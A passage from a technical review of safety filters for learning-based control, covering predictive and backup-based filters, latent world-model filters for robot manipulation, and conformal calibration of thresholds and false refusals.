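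If the cart coasts instead, it ends up 1.0 metre from the wall at 2 m/s and needs exactly 1.0 metre to stop. Any acceleration would leave too little room, so coasting is the smallest change that works. The plan is to coast for one step and then brake fully for ten, which stops the cart just as it reaches the wall.

This plan has eleven steps, so the filter has to look at least that far ahead. With a horizon of five steps, it could plan to slow down by at most 1 m/s, so it would find no plan that ends at a standstill, even if the wall were a kilometre away. The builder can fix this with a longer horizon, which takes more computing time, or a larger terminal set, which takes more work to verify.

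After the cart has coasted for one step, the other ten actions are still a safe plan, because the cart is exactly where the model predicted and those actions bring it from there to a standstill. The filter can always add an eleventh action, staying still, to make the plan full-length again. The same argument applies at every later step, so once the filter has found a plan, it always has the working fallback that Hsu and colleagues' theorem requires.

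Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the machine may have to leave again under a controller known to be safe. With such a set, the filter may not find a new full-length plan. It then looks for a plan one step shorter, which must exist because the rest of the previous plan qualifies. It keeps shortening the plan until it finds a full-length one again or reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

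### When the brakes are weaker than the model predicts

If the brakes deliver only 1.8 m/s², the cart needs 1.11 metres to stop after coasting but has only 1.0. The filter accepts coasting anyway. After one step of braking, the cart is slightly faster and closer to the wall than predicted, and the filter can no longer find a safe plan. The rest of the old plan is still full braking, which is the best the cart can do, but the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

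The simplest remedy is to plan with the weakest brakes the cart might have. A filter that assumed maximum braking of 1.8 m/s² would have replaced the same proposed action with braking at about 1 m/s². If the brakes then delivered the full 2 m/s², the cart could stop 10 centimetres short of the wall.

Not every error has such an obvious worst case, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten all the limits in the plan. The further ahead a step is, the more the prediction may be wrong, and the larger the margin. At step i, the limits shrink by the fraction

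εᵢ = ε · (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

Here ε is the margin for one step of error, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly a controller can bring the machine back to its plan after a disturbance. When ρ is low, errors shrink quickly, so the margin soon stops growing.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to standing upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by 2% one step ahead, 20% ten steps ahead and 38% at the end of the 20-step plan. Beyond 57 steps, the formula would leave no room, so a longer plan can make a filter more conservative.

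The model started with a little data from around the hanging position. The filter allowed plans only through states where the model's predictions were precise enough, and the region of allowed states grew as more data came in. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds of movement, the pendulum stood upright and had never broken a limit. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning agent broke the limits.

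Another way to allow for errors is to plan a tube instead of a single path. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this for machines with linear dynamics and disturbances of limited size. The filter plans an ideal path z with actions v, and a simple controller corrects any deviation from it:

u = v + K(x − z).

Here u is the action the machine carries out, x is its actual state, and K sets how strongly it corrects. The builder calculates a set that the machine's deviation from the ideal path can never leave while this controller is running. The ideal path then has to stay far enough from every limit for the whole tube around it to be safe. For example, if the cart can deviate by up to 5 centimetres, the path has to end at least 5 centimetres from the wall. The path must also leave some braking power unused for the controller's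 corrections.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the filter for nonlinear machines keeps the machine safe at all times with a chosen probability. The proof requires the following:

- The builder knows a terminal set and a controller that keeps the machine safe from there.
- Some controller can bring the machine back toward its plan after a small deviation.
- The model's error bounds hold at every step of the run with the chosen probability, and they change gradually from one state to the next.
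- The filter finds a plan at the first step.
- The model error it tolerates is small enough for the margins.

For the last condition, the theorem shows that for any margin there is some error small enough, but not how small the error must be. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the pendulum's margins by running simulations, so the guarantee in that test depended on how reliable the simulations were.

### Recovering when no plan exists

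A gust of wind or an underestimated load can still push a machine into a state with no safe plan. The optimisation problem then has no solution, so the filter can't return an action at the point when one is most needed.

When no safe plan exists, engineers often soften the limits. The filter first finds the smallest total amount by which a plan must break them. It then finds the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed action without exceeding that total. If a safe plan exists, the smallest total is zero and the filter works as before. The first search doesn't depend on the agent's proposal, so it can run while the agent is still choosing an action.

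This always gives an answer, but the machine may never get back to a state with a safe plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solve this problem by tightening the limits for later steps and giving extra weight to violations at the end of the plan. Their measure of danger is

h(s) = min [α · ξ_N + Σ ‖ξᵢ‖],

where ξᵢ is the amount by which the plan breaks the limits at step i, ξ_N is the violation at the end, and α is its weight. They prove that h falls at every step until it reaches zero, when a safe plan exists again. A neural network could learn to estimate h, which would make it a kind of safety critic.

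The proof assumes that the machine follows its model after the disturbance. Softening also works only for limits a machine can cross and recover from, such as a lane marking or a maximum temperature. For the cart with weak brakes, a softened filter would select full braking, but the cart would still hit the wall.

### Planning with neural networks

Most predictive filters use either equations written by engineers or statistical models that become slow with a lot of data. Neural networks can learn more complicated movements, but a planner can exploit their mistakes and choose an escape route that wouldn't work in reality, just as a search for the best critic score exploits the critic's mistakes.

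Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this with a filter called UPSi. It uses five networks that each predict the next state and how much it varies by chance. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. For a single state variable, the filter's measure of certainty is

g = chance variance / (chance variance + variance between the networks).

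If the chance variance is 9, g is 0.9 when the variance between the networks is 1 and 0.5 when it is also 9. Every step of the plan must have a g above a threshold, which Frauenknecht and colleagues set to 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the task. Because g is a ratio, the filter allows more disagreement between the networks where the machine's movements are naturally noisy.

UPSi also surrounds each planned state with an ellipsoid meant to contain every state the machine could actually reach. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain all these states if the networks are right on average wherever they are certain, never underestimate the noise, and describe a machine whose behaviour changes smoothly. They also ran 100,000 simulations of a pole on a cart, and every run stayed inside the ellipsoids. For this check, they used a highly accurate model and assumed they knew the constants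 in the formula.

They then tested a simplified version in simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone. They compared it with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also plans with several networks but has no certainty requirement. Agents trained with UPSi broke fewer limits during training than those trained with XMPSC, especially with the pole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. The table shows how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and how long it took to compute one.

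| Task | No plan found: UPSi | No plan found: XMPSC | Time per decision: UPSi | Time per decision: XMPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.68 s | 0.41–9.05 s |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10.0–25.8 s | 4.7–37.2 s |

Only the pendulum version is fast enough for real-time control, since ten seconds per decision is too slow for a drone. The two filters also use different solvers, so the times are weak evidence of which method is inherently faster.

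After training, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, while XMPSC changed at most 39%. This suggests that the drone still relied heavily on UPSi to stay level. Many of the changes may have been tiny, though, so they didn't necessarily stop the drone from doing its task.

The simplifications break the formal guarantee. The tested version leaves out some of the error in the ellipsoids and checks certainty only along the middle of the plan. The ellipsoids covered 40% of the predicted variation for the drone and 95% for the pole. If UPSi finds no new plan, it follows the rest of its previous one, and once that runs out, it lets the agent's own action through. Judging by the experiments, requiring certainty probably helps in practice, but they don't show that the full method would be fast or permissive enough to use.

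### Simulating one fixed fallback

A filter can avoid most of this computation by checking a single escape route, such as braking or moving to an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods.

Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's policy for one step and then the fallback. If the simulated run avoids the failure set and ends in the terminal set, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

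A backup control barrier function (Backup CBF) simulates the fallback from the current state and measures the safety margin along the way. It then considers the actions that don't reduce this margin too quickly and picks the one closest to the agent's. The machine never carries out the fallback, so its movements can be smoother.

The third method, gatekeeper, tries many possible times for switching to the fallback. If any of them gives a safe run, it lets the agent continue and picks the latest safe switching time.

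Kim and colleagues point out that the first two methods are short-sighted because they only check whether the fallback would work almost immediately after an action. An agent may be passing through a place where the fallback would fail, on its way to one where it would work. For example, a car can safely drive across an empty level crossing even though stopping on it would be dangerous. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the agent's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. A similar result holds for Backup CBF, except possibly at the edge of the region where Backup CBF leaves the agent's action unchanged.

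In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to hide in a side pocket. With the two short-sighted methods, it kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and went on to the goal. In a second simulation, a car drove in a clear lane, and its fallback was to move to an empty lane further across. The short-sighted methods made it change lanes for no reason.

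| Method | Agent in control, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Agent in control, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

These figures are averages over only five runs per scenario, and the scenarios suit gatekeeper. All three methods took less than 30 milliseconds per decision on average.

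However, gatekeeper has to predict what the agent will do up to 10 seconds ahead in the hallway, while model predictive shielding has to predict only the agent's next step. Predicting further ahead is easy with a fixed controller, but a learning agent may explore at random or change its policy in the meantime, and then it won't follow the run that gatekeeper checked.

As with any filter, a weak fallback makes all three methods intervene more often. A cart on a straight track would gain nothing from a full planner, because full braking is already its best escape. But if the vehicle is a car that can also swerve, a full planner can find ways out that a fixed fallback would miss.

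### A miniature racing car

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a predictive filter on a physical 1:28-scale car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or three quarters of a second, ahead. Its model included tyre grip, which matters when a car corners hard.

The terminal set contained states in which the car was close to the middle of the track, pointing forward and moving at a steady speed, because requiring every plan to end at a standstill would have made the car slow. Tearle and colleagues computed this set for 21 track curvatures. They then ran 1,000 searches for a state from which the car would leave the set, and found none.

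In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick and deliberately missed corners or swerved toward the wall. The filter kept the car on the track when the driver did this and left safe driving almost unchanged. In the second, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller while driving the car itself. At first the network tried to cut corners, and the filter often had to correct it. After a few rounds of training, it needed almost no major corrections. The filter also kept the car safe while it stopped for retraining, so the process could run without a person.

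Tearle and colleagues show individual drives but don't report how many laps the car completed or how often it crossed the boundary, so we can't calculate a miss rate. The setup also didn't meet all the conditions for a guarantee. The terminal set is valid only on stretches of constant curvature, not where one stretch joins the next. The team softened the track limits so that the filter could always find a plan. The filter also treated the model as exact and didn't tighten the limits to allow for model error. The car still stayed on the track in the drives they show, perhaps because the terminal set was cautious and the filter replanned often.

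A motion-capture system tracked the car's position and direction, and the filter estimated the full state from these measurements. All the guarantees above assume that the filter has the correct state. A robot that relies on its own camera has to estimate the state from images, and may not even have a list of the variables that matter.

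## Filtering from camera images with a learned world model

A robot arm might have to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A person can see a spill in a photograph, but it is very hard to define one as a condition on positions and speeds, or to write equations for how a soft bag and its contents move. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews earlier filters for camera images, which needed either known equations of motion or a separate model that marked the unsafe parts of each image.

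Recognising a spill in an image isn't enough either, because a spill can become unavoidable before any sweets are visible. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that learns to recognise when failure has become unavoidable, using recordings and labelled images.

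### From images to a safety value

Their latent safety filter first uses an encoder network to compress the camera images into a latent z, a list of numbers summarising what the images show. A second network learns to predict the next latent from the current one and an action, z′ = f(z, a). Together, the two networks form a world model. For the bag, the encoder was DINOv2, already trained on a large general collection of pictures, so the team only had to train the second network. They used 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one.

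Next, the team marked the images in which sweets had visibly spilled and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to output a negative number for these images and a positive number for the rest. The latents with negative outputs form the filter's failure set. To find the unsafe set, the filter computes a safety value V with the reachability calculation described for safety critics, using ℓ in place of a measured distance and a predicted latent in place of the real next state.

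A critic and a fallback policy learn together in simulated runs inside the world model. This stage causes no real spills and requires no demonstrations of how to recover. Each run starts from a recorded image and lasts only a few steps (25 in one experiment), because longer predictions drift away from the data.

On the robot, the filter runs 15 times a second. It predicts the latent the proposed action would lead to and allows the action if V is above a threshold (0.3 for the bag). Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

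### Results with a car, blocks and a bag

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car driving past a round obstacle, a problem simple enough that the unsafe set can be computed exactly. Working from images and the car's heading, the filter labelled about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. For a critic trained on the car's exact position and motion, the rates were 5.0% and 1.0%. The image-based fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, and the fallback using exact position and motion did so from 246. Using images therefore reduced performance only slightly, but the training data covered the car's possible movements well. When the team left right turns out of the data, the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. Treating unsafe states as safe is more dangerous. *When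 World Models Lie* (2026) points out that the filter intervenes late if its world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. The task policy was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over. For comparison, the team trained SQRL's critic on the same world model and classifier. Each row of the table covers 50 trials.

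| Filter | Red block fell | Safe but unfinished | Safe and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| SQRL's critic, threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% | 68% |
| SQRL's critic, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% | 8% |
| Latent safety filter | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The latent filter let a block fall in one trial in five, only one failure fewer than the stricter version of SQRL's critic, but it finished the task in all the remaining trials.

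To get a policy that would reliably cause spills in the test with the real bag, the team trained it on lifts by the closed end of a bag they had sealed on the inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. A policy trained on careful lifts lost one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, probably because they are stiffer and move differently.

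As with the fried egg, the world model had to learn from real failures, and 150 spills would be a serious loss if the bag held something more valuable than sweets.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

This filter doesn't change the task policy's actions until the safety value reaches the threshold, then discards the whole proposed action, including any harmless part. When the policy proposes lifting the bag by the closed end, the fallback stops the arm, which may never finish the task.

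Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed a filter that makes smaller corrections. Like Backup CBF, it uses a control barrier function to limit how quickly the safety value may fall. Let Q(z, a) be the safety value after action a, and let a_f be the fallback's action. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

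Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, a_f) − ε).

The bracketed term on the right is the current safety margin above the threshold ε. With α = 0.85, one action may use at most 15% of it. If the margin is 0.4, the next action must leave at least 0.34, so the filter starts to slow the robot well before the margin runs out.

The safety values from the original method don't work well in this rule, for two reasons. First, the classifier is trained only on the labels "safe" and "failed", so its score stays nearly constant across safe images and drops suddenly at a failure. Most actions therefore look equally safe until just before a failure. To fix this, the team blends the latents of a safe and a failed example in random proportions and penalises the classifier when its slope at the blended point differs from a chosen value. In a simulated car, this cut the largest jump in the score between consecutive steps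 by 86%, with similar accuracy and no extra labels.

The second reason is that the critic trains only on runs of the fallback policy, so it rarely evaluates the actions a task policy would propose, such as dragging the bag along the table. The team therefore took half of the runs from a task policy. Without this step, the filter behaved erratically and let the bag spill in 20% of trials. But the task policy must already exist and stay fixed while the critic trains, so it is unclear how well the method would suit an agent that is still learning.

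In the simulation, smoothing reduced the average correction size by 45% compared with switching, and no car hit an obstacle with either filter. However, both filters used the new classifier, which had made the switching filter's corrections larger. Compared with switching based on the original classifier, the reduction was about 27%.

The improvement was clearer on the robot. The team ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag.

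| Filter | Spilled | Safe but not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, original classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The policy never spilled from one of the starting positions even without a filter, so only 40 trials per filter tested spill prevention. A filter that allowed spills in 7% of such trials would have about a 5% chance of showing none in 40. Most of the remaining stalls with the smoothed classifier probably happened because the corrections moved the arm into positions the policy had never learned to handle.

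### Facts the camera doesn't show

Some failures, unlike a spill, are not visible even once they happen. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax reached 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted it in all 20 trials, while one with only a colour camera failed to lift it in 17. The colour-only filter intervened, often early, but its fallback usually left the pan on the hotplate.

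This happened in a simulated version, where a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but the colour images show the damage only after it leaves. The colour-only fallback learned to stop inside the zone, which kept every image looking safe while the vehicle overheated.

To measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y, Kim and colleagues estimate the share of uncertainty it removes,

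(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the wax, the colour images scored 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80. Accuracy would have made this gap look much smaller, since a simple classifier was right 87% of the time with colour images and 97% with infrared.

Their second experiment involved pouring from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see, but they don't show whether the bottle is full, so the filter couldn't reliably predict a spill. With only a colour camera, the world model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it did so for only one movement in 50 trials. A filter with a high score can therefore recognise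 a failure but may be unable to predict one.

Predictions also have to be compared with what actually happened. Even then, overall accuracy for the rice was almost the same with and without touch. The difference appeared only in cases where the two world models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in 75% of those cases.

### States that share a latent

A filter that uses a latent as its input must classify an action the same way in any two states with the same latent. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter will be wrong in one of them, and a better classifier or critic can't fix this.

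Checking a world model's predictions doesn't necessarily reveal whether its latent state leaves out information needed for safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a short track. The encoder keeps only the angle of the pole and how fast it is changing. Without friction, the cart's position affects neither, so a model can predict the latent perfectly. In two simulated runs with identical latents throughout, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. Even a monitor with the full history of latents and actions couldn't have told the runs apart.

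An encoder can safely discard some safety information if that information can vary only a little. Suppose two states with the same latent can differ by at most 10 centimetres in their distance from the end of the track. A filter can then stay safe by keeping an extra 10 centimetres from the end, plus a margin for prediction errors. Mootz and colleagues prove that the required margin stays finite if the discarded quantities settle down by themselves. No margin is large enough if those quantities can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as they grow.

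They then trained small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra loss for failing to preserve the cart's position. The extra loss reduced the estimated margin for discarded information from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the middle of the track is 1 and the end is 0. With it, safety could in principle be guaranteed on part of the track for 29 of 30 encoders, compared with none of 29 without it. Prediction error did not reveal this difference and was slightly higher on average for the encoders trained with the extra loss. All the encoders received the exact state instead of images, and 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track, so the experiment shows how much a filter could guarantee rather than how often it would fail.

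### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the encoder discarded the missing information or the camera never captured it. In the maze with the movable block, the block was visible in the images but missing from the latent. One fix is to add the safety labels to the world model's training loss, as with the cart. Another is to train a second encoder on the labels and use it only for the filter. This leaves the planner unchanged, and it worked much better than the added loss in the maze comparison by Mootz and colleagues. However, the existing world model can't predict the second encoder's latents.

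In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose image encoders for safety filtering in four simulated tasks, including one where a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. Training the encoder further on the safety task substantially improved collision avoidance, but it changed the latents, so the world model trained on the old ones could no longer be used. The filter then had to score the proposed action directly instead of predicting its result first. DINOv2 did consistently well across the tasks. However, an encoder trained for the particular task could match or beat general-purpose encoders that had no further training.

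A second encoder can't recover information the camera never captured. Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera only during training, when their world model received colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared ones. With this model, the filter lifted the wax in all 20 trials using only the colour camera, up from 3. But the colour images still contained little information about the temperature, so the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than one with an infrared camera. The model probably learned from the extra training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the wax was.

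A builder can also leave the infrared or touch sensor on the robot, or make the filter more cautious. For the rice, Kim and colleagues chose thresholds intended to let through about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both the colour-only filter and the one with touch let through 14%. With an empty bottle, which can't spill, the colour-only filter stopped 82% of pours, compared with 40% for the filter with touch.

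## Calibrating the threshold and counting the safe actions it refuses

The two rice-pouring filters built by Kim and colleagues needed very different thresholds to let through the same share of spills. The filter with touch refused a movement when it predicted a spill probability of 0.24 or higher, while the colour-only filter refused at 0.02 or higher. With a threshold of 0.24, the colour-only filter would have let through more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

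### Why an output of 0.1 is not a 10% risk

A network is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. If it gives 1,000 actions a risk of 0.1 each, about 100 should turn out to be hazardous. Training a network to classify accurately does not ensure calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a large image classifier was much more confident than its accuracy justified, whereas a small network of a 1990s design was well calibrated. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making it more confident. An overconfident filter might give a risk of 0.01 to actions whose true risk is 0.05.

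The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

The builder picks the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that T usually comes out above 1, which makes the network less confident. With T = 2, an output of 0.1 becomes 0.25.

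This correction is an average over all actions with the same output, and it holds only for new actions drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so it can't help a filter separate hazardous actions from safe ones. Many forecasters, such as discounted critics and reachability critics, don't output a probability at all. It is simpler to treat the output as a ranking and find the threshold that gives an acceptable miss rate.

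### Setting the threshold from held-out hazards

Conformal calibration does this in four steps, for a forecaster that gives higher scores to more dangerous actions:

1. Set aside n hazards that play no part in training the forecaster.
2. Score them with the finished forecaster.
3. Choose the miss rate to tolerate, δ.
4. Calculate k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th lowest of the scores as the threshold. The filter refuses every action that scores at least this much.

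In their maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues set aside 600 episodes, 598 of which contained a suitable hazard. They drew one hazard from each of the 598, since hazards from the same episode are not independent. With a tolerance of 2%, the threshold was the 11th-lowest score, because 0.02 × (598 + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to 11.

This works because a new hazard from the same source as the 598 is equally likely to take any place when all 599 are ranked by score. The filter accepts the new hazard only if it scores below the 11th-lowest of the 598, which puts it in one of the lowest 11 places. The chance of that is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

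The argument requires only that the 599 hazards be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The 2% bound therefore holds whatever the scores mean and however good the forecaster is. Even random scores would meet it, but the filter would then refuse about 98% of safe actions. After calibration, a better forecaster results in fewer refusals of safe actions.

A lower tolerance requires more held-out hazards. The rank k must be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A tolerance of 0.1% needs at least 999 held-out hazards, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the lowest hazard score. A single safe action mislabelled as a hazard could then set the threshold so low that the filter refuses nearly everything. Keeping the chance of a catastrophe over 50 hazards below 1% requires a miss rate of about 0.02%, which needs at least 4,999 held-out hazards. Kim and colleagues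 calibrated with 50 real spills and a tolerance of 12%. With only 50 spills, they could not have set the tolerance below about 2%.

### What the 2% refers to

The bound averages over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards, but a builder has only one calibration set. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, point out that the miss rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are independent. With the threshold at the 11th-lowest of 598 scores, the miss rate is between about 1.0% and 2.8% for nine in ten calibration sets, and exceeds 2% for about a third of them. A builder who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 2% would have to use the seventh-lowest score instead.

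The bound also applies to each hazard, not to a whole episode, so the chance of missing at least one grows with every hazard the agent meets.

The bound also doesn't hold for each type of hazard separately. Suppose a filter accepts 20 out of 1,000 hazards, and 100 of the 1,000 come from one particular obstacle. All 20 misses could be among those 100, and the filter would still meet the bound. In the maze, the filter that used the world model's own latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the movable block. The builder could calibrate a second threshold on block hazards alone, which takes at least 49 of them for a 2% tolerance, and use the stricter of that and the overall threshold, but would need to know in advance that the block matters. This filter's scores also hardly depend on where the block is, so a threshold strict enough to avoid the block would refuse many more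 safe actions.

Finally, the calibration hazards in the maze came from random actions. A planner proposes different actions, and a learning agent's proposals keep changing, so the new hazards are no longer exchangeable with the old. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work. For now, a builder has to collect new hazards whenever the agent changes much, or accept that the 2% applies only to the earlier agent.

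### A minimum number of false refusals

Two filters with the same miss rate can refuse very different numbers of safe actions, partly because their latents differ. Mootz and colleagues measure the latent's effect by grouping similar latents and similar actions into cells. They then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

If a filter makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse without accepting any recorded hazard. The filter has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including all the safe actions in those cells, but it can accept every other cell. For example, if 450 out of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, the filter has to refuse at least 45% of safe actions.

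The measure needs only labelled recordings, but it depends on cell size. Larger cells mix more safe actions with hazards, so overlaps are comparable only when the cells are the same size. A trained classifier can also do better than the minimum because it can distinguish actions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs. The first was a classifier on the latent of an unchanged world model. The other two were the remedies from the previous section, which add the safety labels to the world model's training loss or train a separate encoder on the labels alone. All three designs received the same camera images and the ball's position and speed, and all had a tolerance of 2%.

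| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Labels added to the training loss | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The two rates slightly above 2% are within the margin of error. The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other designs and accepted far fewer block hazards.

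To check that the block explained the difference, Mootz and colleagues generated 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Adding the labels to the training loss raised the share of correctly separated pairs to only 10%, compared with 86% for the separate encoder.

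The next table shows the share of safe actions refused at other tolerances. The last row is for a classifier of the same kind that receives the exact positions of the ball and the block from the simulator.

| Tolerated miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Labels added to the training loss | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
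| Separate encoder | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Exact positions | 60.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |

With the separate encoder, the filter refused 7% of safe actions at a tolerance of 10%, 16% at 2%, and 28% at 0.2%. With the world model's latent, the filter did just as well at a tolerance of 20%, probably because it can catch four fifths of hazards without knowing where the block is, but at 0.2% it refused two thirds of safe actions. A builder who compares filters at a loose tolerance could therefore pick one that refuses too many safe actions to be useful at the tolerance the machine needs.

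At every tolerance, the classifier given the exact positions refused more safe actions than the one using the separate encoder, even though the positions contained all the information it needed. It apparently used that information poorly. The percentages therefore apply only to these classifiers, and a better one might refuse fewer safe actions with the same latent.

### What false refusals do to a planner

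Mootz and colleagues then had a planner steer the ball toward a goal while each filter screened the planner's actions, with braking as the fallback. They ran 150 episodes per filter, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. In the table, the first two columns are shares of those 109 episodes and the last two are shares of all 150. "Stalled" means the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions.

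| Filter | Reached the goal | Stalled | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to the training loss | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The planner got stuck in most episodes when the filter refused 30% of safe actions instead of 16%. It can't reach the goal if the filter refuses the only way forward every time the planner proposes it. With the separate encoder, the ball reached the goal as often as it did without a filter, and far fewer episodes ended in a collision.

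This filter let the ball hit walls more often than the other two latent filters, perhaps partly because the ball stalled more often under those filters, and a stalled ball can't hit anything. About 7% of its episodes ended in a collision despite the 2% tolerance. This doesn't contradict the bound, because an episode can contain several hazards and the planner's hazards differ from the random ones used for calibration. The separate encoder also used a different classifier, trained together with the encoder. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model, so it is good evidence that the latent can matter this much, but it doesn't establish that a separate encoder is always best.

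### Adjusting the threshold while the machine runs

A threshold chosen before deployment can't respond when conditions change. Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès, changes the tolerance after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the long-run error rate the builder wants, αₜ is the tolerance in use at step t, and λ sets how fast αₜ changes. errₜ is 1 if the last prediction was wrong by more than the method had allowed for, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the tolerance by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel out when one step in five is an error.

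Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this rule to filters that use a learned safety value on a latent. Their method is called ACoFi. Before each action, the critic predicts a safety value Q. One step later, ACoFi recalculates the value from the new camera image and records by how much Q was too high, or zero if it wasn't. From all the overestimates so far, it takes a margin q large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of them. It lets the task policy's next action through only if

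Q − q > γε + (1 − γ)l,

where l is the current distance from failure, γ is the critic's discount and ε is the safety value the builder wants to keep. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

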